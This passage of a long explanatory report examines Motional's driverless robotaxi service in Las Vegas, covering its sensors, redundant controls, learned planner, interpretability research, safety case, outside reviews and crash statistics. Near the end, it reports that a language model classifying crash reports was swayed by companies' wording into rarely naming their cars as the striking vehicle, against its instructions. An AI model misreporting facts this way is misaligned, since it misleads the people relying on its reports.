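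| Long-range lidar | 1 | Reflected laser pulses | Distance in every direction, up to about 300 metres |

These add up to 29, but Motional's *Level 4 Autonomous Vehicles* advertises "over 30 sensors" without itemising them. The two figures may reflect different versions of the car or different ways of counting.

At 45 mph, a car takes about 15 seconds to cover 300 metres, so the long-range lidar can detect a stopped lorry well before the car has to brake. According to Motional's account of the car's development, some of the short-range radar works with the automatic emergency braking.

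Each type of sensor makes up for weaknesses in the others. Cameras can tell a red light from a green one, but Laura Major told Korea JoongAng Daily that they are "not very good at doing depth estimation". Lidar measures depth directly and works in the dark, but it cannot read the colour of a traffic light. The sensors' fields of view overlap, so the car still has a complete view if something briefly blocks one of them, which will happen often in a dusty city. Motional's *DriverlessEd Chapter 7* (2023), a guide for the public, describes jets of air or water that clean some of the sensors and coatings that shed water from others.

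The car also carries a detailed map of lanes, traffic controls and pedestrian crossings. On the Strip, a camera could miss a traffic light among the giant screens and casino signs. The map gives the light's position, so the software can search for it there.

### A second set of controls

In an ordinary car, the driver can compensate for some failures, for example by turning the wheel with more effort if the power steering fails. The Ioniq 5 robotaxi has no driver to do this, so Hyundai and Motional duplicated its steering, braking, computing and power supply. It also has backup communication paths and backup steering-angle sensors.

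Engineers call a system fail-safe if it goes into a safe state when something breaks, and fail-operational if it keeps working. The air conditioning can switch off when it fails, but steering has to be fail-operational for at least a few seconds, because a car that loses its steering on a bend will leave its lane before it can stop.

Duplicate components are useful only if a single fault cannot disable both. Motional gives its controllers independent power and communication paths, because two controllers sharing a power supply would both stop if it failed. Separate paths do not help if both controllers run the same faulty software, since both will make the same mistake.

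Automatic emergency braking is one check on the main driving system. It runs all the time on its own sensing and control hardware, and brakes when the car is about to hit something in front of it, regardless of the planner's output. Unlike the main system, it does not plan a route or predict what a pedestrian intends.

### From written rules to a learned planner

Motional's 2023 guide describes three separate programs called perception, prediction and planning. Perception found and classified the objects around the car. Prediction tracked each object and estimated, ten times a second, where it would go next. Planning then chose a lane, a speed and when to turn or brake, following programmed rules such as keeping a safe distance from the car in front.

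Engineers can inspect this kind of design one program at a time. If the car brakes for a plastic bag, they can check whether the perception program misclassified it as a solid object or the planning program reacted too strongly to it. But each program receives only the previous program's output, and engineers have to write rules for a great many situations.

Balajee Kannan, Motional's vice president of autonomy, gave Tech Brew (2025) the example of a car that needs to turn left at a junction where traffic has backed up. A rule-based planner keeps trying to enter the turning lane within the same small window, and gets stuck if other cars fill it. A human might move over earlier, or drive past and turn left further on. Kannan said a learned planner could pick up this behaviour from examples.

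Motional calls the replacement "AI-first". It began by combining prediction and planning in one learned system with three parts. A scene encoder turns the surroundings into a compact numerical description, a generator proposes possible paths, and a ranker scores them. At Kannan's junction, the generator might propose joining the queue early, waiting for a gap near the light, or driving on.

Combining prediction and planning helps because other drivers respond to what the car does. If the software first predicts that the cars in the next lane will keep going, and only then looks for a gap, it may never find one. A joint system can account for a driver being likely to make room once the robotaxi signals and starts to move over.

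Motional's longer-term plan is for one learned system to handle everything from sensing to steering, which engineers call "end-to-end" driving. *How Motional's Robotaxi is Making Driverless Vehicles a Safe, Reliable and Accessible Reality* (Hyundai Motor Group, 2026) described Motional in January as still moving towards this. The eventual goal is what Motional calls a Large Driving Model, trained on a huge amount of driving data. Major said that month that nobody had yet built an end-to-end system that met Level 4 safety standards.

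Motional's self-assessment for 2026 still shows perception, localisation, planning and control as separate blocks, so the cars now carrying passengers do not use a single network to connect the cameras to the steering. Localisation works out where the car is on the map, and control turns the planned path into steering and braking. "AI-first" therefore seems to mean that learned models handle much more of the driving than before, including choosing the path.

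### Training and testing the planner

Motional says it trains its system with supervised, unsupervised and reinforcement learning. In supervised learning, the software learns from examples with the right answer attached, such as a picture with a label on every cyclist. Unsupervised learning finds patterns in data without such labels. In reinforcement learning, the software tries actions in a simulator and receives a score for the results.

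The simulator is valuable because a planner that only imitates recorded trips has few examples of how to recover from its own mistakes. If it drifts 20 centimetres towards the kerb, its next decision may be worse because good drivers are rarely in that position. Motional also uses closed-loop training, in which each action changes the situation the planner faces next, so it can learn to correct the drift.

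*Why an Exceptional Coach is Needed for Autonomous Vehicles* (Major, 2025) compares this training to the work of a sports coach, who has to teach the right thing at the right time. Motional also searches its fleet's recordings for rare events and trains the system on them, because an ordinary hour on Las Vegas Boulevard may contain little that the planner has not already learned.

Motional uses two kinds of simulation to test new software. Synthetic simulation creates situations in a virtual world, including some too dangerous to stage. Resimulation replays an event that a real car recorded, with the new software driving. Motional says every new major release goes through 15 years' worth of simulated driving.

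Replays of recorded drives are realistic, but they get harder to interpret when the new software behaves differently from the old. If the new software brakes where the recorded car kept moving, the simulator has to estimate how the driver behind would have reacted. Closed-course tests help show whether the simulation matches a physical car, and public roads bring up situations that nobody thought to simulate.

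Engineers make small changes every day and promote the best versions to release candidates. A version meant for driverless use gets a longer round of tests, and Motional's Safety Review Board decides whether to release it. Repeating the tests is especially important for a learned planner, because retraining it to handle cyclists better could also change how it behaves at a junction with no cyclists. With a rule-based planner, an engineer who changes one rule usually has some idea of what it will affect.

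### Cheaper software, but the same expensive car

Motional previously built separate models for specialised tasks. It argues that a general foundation model can adapt to many tasks with less dedicated work, and that this will make new cities cheaper to enter. Hyundai Motor Group says simpler software will also allow faster updates.

This is plausible. Someone has to write and maintain each special rule for Las Vegas, and some of those rules will be wrong in Pittsburgh. A planner that has learned how people behave around double-parked vans may need only some extra training in a second city.

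But Motional has not shown the saving yet. Its driverless public service operates in one city, so there is no second launch to compare with the first. The car also still uses a detailed map, which someone has to make and update for each new area. Weather adds more work, since a car that drives well in a Nevada sandstorm may not drive well in Pennsylvania snow.

The redesign also does little to reduce the cost that Aptiv's Kevin Clark complained about in 2024, which was mainly for hardware. Better software does not by itself remove any of the 29 sensors or the duplicate steering and brakes. Motional could perhaps use fewer or cheaper sensors later if the software could work with them, but it would then have to show that the car was still safe.

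### Why did the car stop?

A learned planner's decisions are harder to explain than those of a rule-based planner because they come from a very large number of numerical settings, none of which corresponds to a rule such as "brake for cyclists". Engineers can see that the car stopped and what its sensors recorded, but they may not be able to tell which part of the scene made it stop.

Researchers from Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) tried to solve this with the Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net), which they described in *Nature* in September 2026. According to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, the researchers insert a module into the middle of a learned planner. The module translates the planner's internal numbers into concepts that people understand, such as "approaching stopped vehicle" or "close to cyclist". The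 last part of the planner then has to use those concepts to choose a path, and the car displays them as it drives.

The concepts CW-Net displays are also inputs to its decision, so they affect what the car does. The researchers call this "causally faithful". If a second program instead generated the explanation for why the car braked, that explanation could sound sensible and be wrong.

The researchers trained the module on 130 million examples of driving scenes, each labelled with several concepts. They also trained it to copy the original planner's decisions, so that adding explanations would not make the driving worse. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) reports that CW-Net's driving performance differed from that of leading algorithms by less than 1 per cent. Tomov is an engineer at Motional and one of the study's senior authors.

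The team put CW-Net on a Motional robotaxi with a safety operator. MIT News describes tests on a private track, while Tomov says the team also collected data on public roads around Las Vegas.

In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. CW-Net's display accurately showed that the planner was reacting to a stopped vehicle, although no such vehicle existed. Engineers need this information because improving how the car recognises cones would not have fixed the problem.

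In another test, emergency braking stopped the car for a cyclist every time. The planner was ignoring the cyclist and had chosen a path that would have caused a collision. The operator had assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist, and became more careful near cyclists after learning from CW-Net that it was not.

The cyclist test is good evidence for keeping an independent braking system around a learned planner. It also shows that counting only collisions can be misleading, since every run would have counted as a success even though the planner made the same dangerous mistake each time.

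In larger online studies, non-experts viewed simulations based on real driving in Las Vegas. Those who saw CW-Net's explanations were significantly better at predicting what the car would do next.

These results may not apply directly to the cars now in service. The team used an earlier, experimental planner with known gaps, so the cyclist error does not show that today's planner ignores cyclists. CW-Net can give explanations only in terms of the concepts it has learned, and the researchers want to add more. The average performance loss was below 1 per cent, but the loss could be larger in some rare situations. Tomov presents the method as research that regulators might one day require, and does not report that Motional uses it in the passenger service.

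The test operator could slow down after reading CW-Net's display, but a passenger in the back seat of a driverless car has no pedals. In a driverless car, CW-Net would be most useful to engineers, both before a release and when they investigate an unexpected stop.

### Teaching reasons with nuReasoning

Motional has also tried to improve the planner's judgement in rare situations by giving it examples with reasons attached. In September 2026 it released nuReasoning, a collection of 20,000 short driving clips made with the University of California, Los Angeles. Outside researchers can use it free for academic work. *nuReasoning* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the collection as training and test material for driving systems that combine vision, language and action. These systems take in images and instructions, and can both plan a path and explain their reasoning in words.

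Motional (2026) gives the example of a car that stops in a construction zone at night. According to the clip's notes, a small animal was crossing ahead, and barriers and the animal's uncertain movement ruled out going around it. To an outside observer, the car might seem to have stopped because it could not find a way through. A system trained only on the recorded path could learn to stop in construction zones, but training it on the reason as well gives it a better chance of learning to stop for the animal.

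To find the clips, Huang and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rate recordings from Motional's cars for difficulty on a scale of 1 to 10. Human experts then reviewed those that scored 5 or more and confirmed about 82 per cent as rare, difficult situations. An odd sight counted only if it changed how the car drove, so a man in a chicken costume on the pavement would not qualify unless the car had to slow down for him.

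Each clip lasts 20 seconds and centres on a moment when the car had to make a decision. There are three kinds of notes:

- **Spatial** notes describe where things are and how they are moving.
- **Decision** notes give the car's action and the reasons for it.
- **Counterfactual** notes consider other actions the car could have taken, and rate them as safe, suboptimal or unsafe.

AI models drafted the decision and counterfactual notes, which experts then reviewed in two stages. Before corrections, the experts agreed with about 85 per cent of the decision notes but only 76 per cent of the counterfactual ones, probably because nobody can observe what would have happened if the car had acted differently. The final ratings are still judgements about risk, and some could be wrong.

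Huang and colleagues found that training models on the notes made them much better at answering questions about driving. It also improved their planned paths, even when the researchers switched off written reasoning during planning, which suggests that the notes improved the planning itself. This matters for a robotaxi, which has little time to generate text before it must brake.

The notes are still a different kind of explanation from CW-Net's concepts, because the AI that drafted them could see what the car did next and wrote a reason to fit it. Huang and colleagues say the notes are not recovered intentions. A model trained on them may drive better and give convincing reasons, but those reasons may not be what caused it to act.

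### From a fault to a stop

The car constantly checks for faults in its software and in hardware such as the steering motor. Programs called fault collectors run on the main computer, in Hyundai's vehicle platform, and in two vehicle interface controllers, which connect Motional's software to the platform. The two controllers also monitor the health of the system.

Suppose that the main steering motor fails while the car is travelling at 35 mph:

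1. A measurement from the motor goes outside its permitted range, and the system generates a fault code.
2. The fault collectors pass this on, and the driving system assesses how serious it is.
3. The backup steering keeps the car in its lane.
4. The system chooses a stopping manoeuvre to match the fault. Motional's range goes from a controlled stop to maximum braking.
5. The car comes to a halt and does not drive itself again until staff have reviewed and cleared it.

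The choice in the fourth step involves a trade-off, because no single kind of stop suits every fault. For illustration, a car braking gently at 2 metres per second squared takes about eight seconds and 61 metres to stop from 35 mph, while one braking hard at 8 metres per second squared takes about two seconds and 15 metres. Hard braking could injure an unbelted passenger or cause the car behind to hit the robotaxi. Gentle braking is more comfortable, but the damaged car has to keep steering for four times as long.

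If the backup steering works, the gentler stop is probably better, and the car may have time to move to a safer place. If the car could no longer detect what was ahead, the extra 46 metres would be much more dangerous.

In a more serious failure, Hyundai's platform loses contact with Motional's controllers and receives no commands. The platform can detect this by itself and start braking. This last protection does not depend on the planner or the computer that runs it.

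If a passenger opens a door while the car is moving, the car must stop as soon as it safely can. If a passenger tampers with the controls, the system ignores the input and displays a warning. It can also stop the car and alert Motional's staff, who may send a field team.

### A blocked lane at a casino

Many awkward situations arise without any malfunction. On a test ride in January with a safety operator on board, a reporter for Korea JoongAng Daily saw a taxi cut in front of the robotaxi in the driveway of the Mandalay Bay hotel. The robotaxi stopped and changed lanes without help. It also waited behind a badly parked truck on a narrow street until the way was clear.

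Suppose a driverless car arrives at a casino to collect a passenger, but a shuttle van is stopped in the only pick-up lane. The van's rear doors are open, and its driver is unloading suitcases.

The software uses camera images to recognise the van, the driver and the luggage. Lidar measures the gap beside the van, and radar shows that the van is not moving. The map marks the space to the left as an exit lane. The software predicts that the driver will keep walking between the van and the kerb and the van will probably stay where it is for now.

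The planner compares waiting, squeezing past the open doors, and using the exit lane. Squeezing past would bring the car too close to the driver, and the exit lane may have cars coming out of it. Waiting scores best, so the car stops at a distance from the van.

After a while, waiting also becomes a poor choice, because taxis are queuing behind the car and the passenger is standing 30 metres away with a suitcase. The driving system cannot predict whether the van will leave in ten seconds or ten minutes, so it requests remote assistance.

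A trained agent connects to the car and receives live information about its situation. The agent may notice a hotel attendant waving traffic through the exit lane and suggest that the car use that lane to go around the van. The agent can only advise, so the driving system checks whether the path is safe before taking it.

If a guest steps into the exit lane when the agent makes a suggestion, the car can reject it and ask for another. This is sensible because the agent's picture may arrive late or leave out something close to the car. The car also still drives itself if the connection is lost. It can stay where it is, although the queue behind it will get longer.

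Because the car can reject the agent's advice, its own errors can leave it stuck. After the van has gone, for example, the planner might still react to a stopped vehicle, as the experimental planner did near the traffic cone. The agent can see that the lane is empty and suggest driving forward, but the same error may cause the car to reject the suggestion, and the agent cannot override it. Someone from Motional would then have to go to the casino and move the car.

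Remote assistance also costs money. In January, about 20 people at Motional's technical centre were monitoring test cars through live video and data, and the company was running 50 to 65 cars a day in two shifts. If all 20 had been on duty with 65 cars on the road, each would have been watching about three. A mature service might need fewer people than testing does. But if every car needed a third of an employee's attention, Motional would still be paying a good part of the wage bill after removing the operator from the driver's seat.

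## Motional's safety case and what its evidence shows

Before Motional took the operators out of its Las Vegas cars, it had to decide that the cars were safe enough without them. It set out its reasons in a safety case, which is a structured, evidence-backed argument that a system poses no unreasonable risk in a stated use. The stated use here is driverless rides in Las Vegas, so the case does not cover driving the same car in snow in Pittsburgh.

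Any car can crash, so a car with "no unreasonable risk" still carries some risk. Somebody has to work out how much remains after all the precautions and decide whether to accept it.

### From a claim to its evidence

A safety case consists of claims, evidence and the arguments that connect them. A claim is a statement that could be false, such as "the car can stop safely if its main steering motor fails". The evidence might be a thousand tests in which engineers switched the motor off. The argument explains why those tests are enough, perhaps because they covered every speed at which the car drives and the sharpest bends on its routes. If all the tests took place on a straight road, they would not be enough to support the claim.

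At the top of its case, Motional claims that its driving system is free of unreasonable risk. It supports this with three narrower claims, which it calls pillars:

- **Operate with Responsibility:** Motional manages safety properly, from staff training to maintenance and remote assistance.
- **Architect for Resilience:** the car stays safe when a component fails or somebody interferes with it.
- **Drive with Competency:** the car drives at least as well as a competent human.

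This structure is based mainly on UL 4600, a standard for evaluating autonomous products. Carmakers already had ISO 26262, which covers faults such as a dead motor, and ISO 21448, which covers systems that work as designed but not well enough, such as a camera that misreads a scene in low sun. *Developing Safety Case for Automated Driving following UL 4600 & ISO 5083* (2026) argues that these older standards are insufficient from Level 3 upwards, where learned software behaves probabilistically. UL 4600 requires a developer to argue that the whole system is safe.

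UL 4600 does not set a maximum crash rate, so companies choose their own targets. Zoox aims to be significantly safer than a human driver and adds the remaining risks into a single total (Zoox, 2026). Motional's stated aim is to match or exceed a competent human. How much the two targets differ depends on which humans each company uses for comparison and what it counts as a failure, although Motional's sounds more modest.

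Here is one line of Motional's argument, followed downwards. The third step is an illustration, and the others come from Motional's own account.

1. The driving system poses no unreasonable risk in the Las Vegas service.
2. It drives at least as well as a competent human.
3. It gives way to a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars in a hotel's pick-up zone.
4. Simulations, closed-course tests and driving on public roads all support this.

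Engineers can vary the pedestrian's speed and the width of the gap thousands of times in simulation, then check the results on a closed course. Motional also uses its public-road miles to estimate whether unknown hazards are rare enough.

Motional measures the results by collisions, near misses, harsh manoeuvres and traffic violations. It compares them with data from expert human drivers, crash statistics for the population and technical risk models. It also asks its vehicle operators for their opinions, which can reveal a problem before it appears in the data.

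The argument still depends on assumptions. For example, real pedestrians may hesitate and double back more often than simulated ones, in which case the claim could be false even if the car passed every simulated test. Motional's online summary lists the metrics but not the scores or pass marks, so an outsider can see what type of evidence Motional uses but cannot check whether the car did well.

### Who decided to launch

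Motional's Safety Review Board, which consists of department heads from across the company, was responsible for deciding whether to remove the operators from the cars. The board approves the safety case, accepts or rejects the remaining risk, and makes what Motional calls "go/no-go decisions" on software, hardware and deployments. If near misses had risen in the last weeks of testing, for example, the board could have kept the operators in the cars.

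Motional has some safeguards against wishful thinking in its safety case. Its safety team looks for gaps in the case and asks for new evidence. Employees can report concerns anonymously or use a "Red Button" process to stop unsafe work. After launch, changes to the software or service area, or new findings from the road, can reopen the case.

Everyone on the board works for a company that missed its 2023 launch date and had promised a driverless service by the end of 2026. That pressure to launch is a good reason to want reviewers who would lose nothing by recommending a delay, though nothing suggests that the board gave way to it.

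### What the outside reviewers checked

Motional names TÜV SÜD, Hyundai Motor Group and Uber as reviewers. Only TÜV SÜD, a German testing company, has no obvious stake in the service beyond its work as an assessor.

TÜV SÜD confirmed that Motional's safety-case programme conforms to an Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium (AVSC) best practice for assessing safety cases. It also assessed the structure of the driverless case and reviewed the supporting evidence against set criteria. Motional reports that TÜV SÜD found the structure to be in line with good industry practice, but does not report a finding that the evidence was sufficient or that the car was safe.

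Motional and Uber both take part in the AVSC, which is an industry body, so TÜV SÜD compared Motional's programme with a practice that the industry had written for itself. It is normal for an industry to write its own technical standards, since most people who understand the subject work in it.

According to EVMagz, TÜV SÜD audited the safety-case programme of Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, and found that it complied with the same AVSC best practice. Waymo has driven hundreds of millions of miles without a human driver, while Motional has only begun to do so. Such an audit reveals little about crashes, because both companies can have a sound process for arguing that their cars are safe, whatever their crash rates turn out to be.

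TÜV SÜD had reviewed Motional once before, ahead of the 2021 tests with an empty driver's seat. It called the result an "AV Permit", a name easily mistaken for a government licence. TÜV SÜD's *AV Permit for Motional* explains that the review was voluntary, because US law did not require a third-party assessment before such tests. Motional then brought TÜV SÜD back to help evaluate the Ioniq 5 (Motional, 2022), so the two have worked together on this car since April 2022. Long experience with a design makes an assessor better informed, but perhaps less likely to question its basic choices.

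Motional had to undergo Uber's safety review to join its network. Uber asks each partner for a safety plan that covers the proposed service, the approach to safety, legal compliance, incident response and safety data reporting (Uber, 2025). Uber's staff discuss the plan with the partner and attend an on-site demonstration. They may also compare selected claims from a safety case with recognised practice.

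Uber says it judges whether a partner's submission is credible "without verifying assumptions and artifacts" behind it, and that it does not review all the test results. It sets no single safety standard or metric for its partners. The partner remains responsible for whether a vehicle is safe enough for public roads, and Uber asks the partner to certify that it can meet this responsibility.

Uber also says one benefit of the programme to its partners is that the two companies will be better placed to "stand together in response to a safety incident". Uber earns money from the rides and needs working robotaxis, but it also has a strong reason to reject a dangerous car, since a serious crash would harm its reputation. These interests conflict, and the review is too light to show which one prevailed.

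Hyundai's review is harder to assess because Motional's safety page describes the scope of the TÜV SÜD and Uber reviews but not of Hyundai's. Hyundai designed and built the car, so it knows the vehicle better than any outsider could. But it is also Motional's majority owner and has provided most of its funding, so its approval is closer to an internal check than an independent one.

All three reviews took place before the launch and examined the reasons for expecting the car to be safe. A crash rate can only be measured afterwards, from what happens on the road. A good reviewer might notice that nobody had tested the backup steering on a bend, but would probably miss a false assumption shared across the industry, which only experience on the road would expose. Reviews are still worth having because a crash rate cannot reveal a problem before the first crash.

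### Motional's mileage totals

Motional's public record on the road consists mainly of mileage totals, which look inconsistent at first:

| Miles | When published | What the total covers |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 million | April 2022 | Autonomous driving, with no at-fault incidents |
| More than 2 million | 2026 | Autonomous driving in several generations of car, with no at-fault incident |
| More than 2.6 million | 2026 | Supervised testing on public roads |
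| More than 1 million | December 2026 | Autonomous driving in Las Vegas |

The totals from 2026 can all be true. AiSeek's *Motional starts driverless Uber robotaxi service with fewer than two dozen vehicles* (2026) reports that the Las Vegas figure includes miles with safety operators on board, so it is probably part of the larger totals. The rest would come from places such as Pittsburgh and Singapore, where Motional has also tested. A total of 2.6 million miles is also consistent with one of more than 2 million. But Motional uses the phrase "without an at-fault incident" only for the lower figure, so it is unclear whether the clean record extends to the other 600,000 miles.

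The 2022 figure is harder to reconcile with the 2.6 million total. If Motional had passed 2 million miles by April 2022 and had reached only 2.6 million by late 2026, it drove at most about 600,000 miles in between. That seems low, because it was running 50 to 65 cars a day in January 2026, and 50 cars driving 50 miles each on 250 days would cover 625,000 miles in a single year. The 2.6 million may therefore be a narrower count, perhaps of recent cars only, or one of the rounded totals may be out of date.

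Motional rebuilt its planner in 2024. Miles that a BMW drove under the old planner's rules in 2019 are some evidence about Motional as an organisation, but very little evidence of how the present software behaves at a casino entrance. Motional had driven at least 2 million of its miles by April 2022, before the rebuild. A total for the current car and software would be smaller than the lifetime total but much more informative.

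### What no incidents in 2 million miles can prove

Even if all 2 million miles were equally relevant, a clean record would not show that the rate is zero. A statistical shortcut called the rule of three estimates how high the rate could plausibly be.

If incidents happen independently at a constant rate *r* per mile, the chance of having none in *n* miles is e^(−*rn*). The highest rate that still leaves a 5 per cent chance of a clean record is the one for which

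e^(−*rn*) = 0.05, so *rn* = 3.0 and *r* = 3 ÷ *n*.

For 2 million miles, *r* is 3 ÷ 2,000,000, or 1.5 incidents per million miles. At 95 per cent confidence, Motional's record is therefore compatible with any rate from zero to about one at-fault incident every 670,000 miles. If only 600,000 miles were relevant to the present system, the upper limit would rise to 5 incidents per million miles.

*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) gives a rate of about 2.1 police-reported crashes per million miles for human drivers in the United States. Most crashes have one driver chiefly at fault, so drivers also cause crashes at roughly this rate. Over 2 million miles, an average driver would be expected to cause about four crashes and would have only a 1.5 per cent chance of causing none. Taken at face value, Motional's record is better than average for common crashes, but its cars carried a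 trained professional whose job was to prevent crashes.

For deaths, the record is practically silent. The same paper gives a US rate of 1.34 per 100 million miles for 2022 and a range of about 1.1 to 1.4 since 2014. By the rule of three, showing that a car kills people no more often than the 2022 average would take

3 ÷ 1.34 × 100 million = 224 million miles

without a single death. At the lower end of the range it would take 273 million, because the safer human drivers are, the longer it takes to show that a car matches them. A single death in that time, even one the car could not have avoided, would raise the requirement from 224 million miles to about 354 million.

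An average human driver would have a 97 per cent chance of covering 2 million miles without a death, so Motional's cars would probably have done so even if they were somewhat more dangerous than human drivers. At the 200 trips a day assumed earlier for ten cars, and an assumed 3 miles a trip, the Las Vegas service would cover 600 miles a day and take about a thousand years to reach 224 million miles.

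### Why the operator and the word "at-fault" weaken the record

When a safety operator brakes in time, they prevent a crash that would have gone on the record. The mileage total therefore measures how well the car and the operator perform together, and Motional has now removed the operator. Its engineers can replay each takeover in simulation to estimate whether the car would have crashed on its own. Those estimates would be better evidence about the driverless car than the clean record, provided the simulated road users behaved realistically.

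Supervision can also have the opposite effect. Uber points out that as a driving system improves and needs fewer interventions, its operator finds it harder to concentrate. A few supervised incidents might therefore happen because the operator trusted the car too much. This is a smaller problem for Motional's purposes, since a driverless car has no operator to intervene.

The restriction to "at-fault" incidents also excludes crashes that the robotaxi helped cause but would not be blamed for. For example, a robotaxi might brake hard for a stopped vehicle that does not exist, as the experimental planner did in Motional's tests with MIT, and a van might hit it from behind. The van's driver would usually be to blame for following too closely, even though a better planner would have kept the passenger out of the crash.

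In *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, Jang (2026) studied federal crash reports from all companies with automated driving systems. In the more serious rear-end crashes between 2021 and 2024, driverless cars hit the vehicle ahead about 12 times for every 100 times another vehicle hit them from behind. Human drivers hit the vehicle ahead as often as they are hit from behind. An at-fault count would leave out most of the driverless cars' rear-end crashes.

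Jang's result is mainly favorable to driverless cars, which seldom run into the vehicle in front. It would be less favorable if they caused the other crashes by stopping abruptly. Jang checked how often the cars were stationary when struck and found no sign of this in rear-end crashes. The analysis covers the whole industry, and most of its driverless cases involve Waymo, so it does not rule out abrupt stopping by Motional's planner.

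Motional's "at-fault" total also depends on who assigns the fault. Jang had a language model read the companies' written accounts of crashes and decide which vehicle had struck the other. In 26 crashes where the recorded points of contact showed that the automated car was the striking vehicle, the model identified it as such in only 7. The companies' wording apparently made the model less likely to name their own cars, even though its instructions were to go by the contact alone. A human reader might do better, but Motional's total should be read with caution until someone outside the company has checked it.

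### Motional in the federal crash reports

Companies that run automated cars must report crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), regardless of who was at fault. These reports should make it possible to check Motional's at-fault claim. Jang combined them up to August 2026 and found 2,450 distinct crashes on public roads across the industry, but gives no separate total for Motional. Motional also doesn't publish a count of all its crashes alongside its claim.

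Counting rows in the files would be a poor way to count crashes, partly because two companies sometimes file on the same crash, as when one owns the car and another employs the person in it. Jang removed about a third of the 3,773 filings because they were duplicates, revised versions, crashes in car parks or cases where the driving system was not engaged.

Companies also record driverless cars differently in these reports. Waymo enters "None" for the driver, while Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors owned, entered a remote operator. Counting only crashes marked "None" gives 456 driverless crashes between 2021 and 2024, 455 of them Waymo's. Including those with a remote operator raises the total to 576. Motional's cars had hardly begun to drive with nobody on board, so the reports for those years contain almost no evidence about them under either definition.

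Tows can also be a misleading measure of crash severity. In 791 cases only the automated car was towed, compared with 159 in which the other vehicle was. A robotaxi company may have to tow a car with just a scratched sensor because the car can no longer drive itself. If Motional reports several tows in its first months, they may reflect how it recovers its cars more than how severe the crashes were.

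The main limitation is that the files record crashes but not miles driven. Ten crashes would be alarming over 100,000 miles but, if minor, an excellent record over 10 million. The files also omit the service's first days because the release that Jang used ended in August. CollisionWeek's *IIHS Finds Waymo Driverless Vehicles Crash 68% Less Often Than Human Drivers* (2026) reports that researchers at the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, consider the federal system inadequate for tracking a large expansion of driverless cars.

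### What stronger evidence looks like

The IIHS published its own study of driverless crashes in July 2026. It could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo because no other company had published enough mileage data, according to Collision Repair Mag. In almost 50 million driverless miles, the IIHS counted 64 crashes of the kind people would normally report to the police. It compared these with 900,509 police-reported crashes in about 222 billion miles of human driving in the same places over the same period. It left out motorways, where Waymo did not yet operate.

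The calculation is simple once both miles and crashes are available:

- Waymo: 64 ÷ 50 = 1.3 crashes per million miles
- Human drivers: 900,509 ÷ 222,000 = 4.1 crashes per million miles

Waymo's rate was 68 per cent lower. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* also reports 81 per cent fewer injury crashes per mile and 85 per cent fewer single-vehicle crashes. Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026) called the study some of the strongest evidence yet that driverless cars can be safer than human drivers.

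Waymo's crash rate was 76 per cent lower than the human rate in Phoenix, 71 per cent lower in Los Angeles and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 per cent higher, but that result is inconclusive because Waymo had driven only about 555,000 miles there. At the overall human rate, that distance would produce about two crashes, so one more or one fewer would have changed the result substantially. Motional's opening fleet, at 600 miles a day, would take two and a half years to drive as far.

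Waymo publishes a larger analysis of its own, which covers 271.3 million driverless miles up to June 2026. It includes crashes regardless of fault and gives these rates per million miles:

| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |

This works out at about 3 crashes causing serious injury or death, where human drivers would have had 58. Waymo bases the benchmarks on police records from the same cities, weighted towards the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury figure to account for unreported crashes. The comparison would be unfair without these adjustments, because human injury rates vary so much by place. The benchmark is 1.95 per million miles in Phoenix and 6.71 in San Francisco, so a national average would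 be a poor benchmark for the Las Vegas Strip.

A company's study of its own safety deserves some suspicion. Waymo reduces it by listing the federal reports it used, so that outsiders can repeat the work. The agreement with the IIHS study also helps, though both studies rely on Waymo's reports and mileage. Insurance claims offer a partly separate check. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) describes an analysis of 25.3 million Waymo miles, in which Waymo had 88 per cent fewer property damage claims and 92 per cent fewer injury claims than human drivers. These claims bear on who was responsible, so they are close to what Motional means by "at-fault", but the people making them have no reason to favour the robotaxi.

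Waymo's advantage in injuries may partly come from robotaxis driving with no occupant to injure, such as on the way to a pickup. Jang found nobody on board in 52 per cent of driverless crashes, and estimated that this explained about 42 per cent of the difference between automated and human-driven cars in how often a crash injured someone. The IIHS knew of the problem but had no way to adjust for it. Empty cars matter less when comparing the total number of crashes, and Waymo also did much better on that measure.

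Quartz (2026) adds that Waymo's cars in these studies drove only on urban roads that the company had mapped in advance. Motional's cars do the same, so the restriction is a weaker objection in Las Vegas than it would be for a car meant to drive anywhere.

Waymo's results over 271 million miles cannot establish whether Motional's cars are safer than human drivers, mainly because they come from another company's car, software and operations. Motional reasonably cites its competitors' lower crash rates as a sign of the industry's progress, since they show that a driverless car can crash less often than human drivers in cities.

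### Launching before the proof exists

Motional could not have produced evidence like Waymo's before it launched, because measuring a driverless crash rate requires driverless miles. More supervised testing would have helped with other questions, but it could not have measured that rate, since the operator would still have been there to prevent crashes.

Starting with a few cars limits the harm if the safety case is wrong. At a combined 600 miles a day, the ten assumed cars would cover 219,000 miles in a year. If they killed people at ten times the national rate, the chance of a death in that year would be about 3 per cent. A thousand such cars would be expected to kill about three people in the same period. AiSeek puts the actual opening fleet at fewer than two dozen cars, which would roughly double the chance of a death but leave it small.

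Uber recommends a gradual path for this reason. The company maps the area and defines its limits, tests with a safety driver, runs the full system as if it were driverless in a controlled setting, and then begins a controlled driverless launch. It must meet set criteria before each step. Supporters can add that delay also harms people if the cars are safer than human drivers, because each year of waiting leaves more trips to humans, who have 4 crashes per million miles.

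One reply is that not everyone at risk agreed to the experiment. A passenger can refuse the match and ask for a human driver, but a pedestrian outside the Westgate has no way to opt out. The argument that delay would lead to more deaths also assumes that Motional's cars will turn out to be safer than human drivers, which is the point in dispute.

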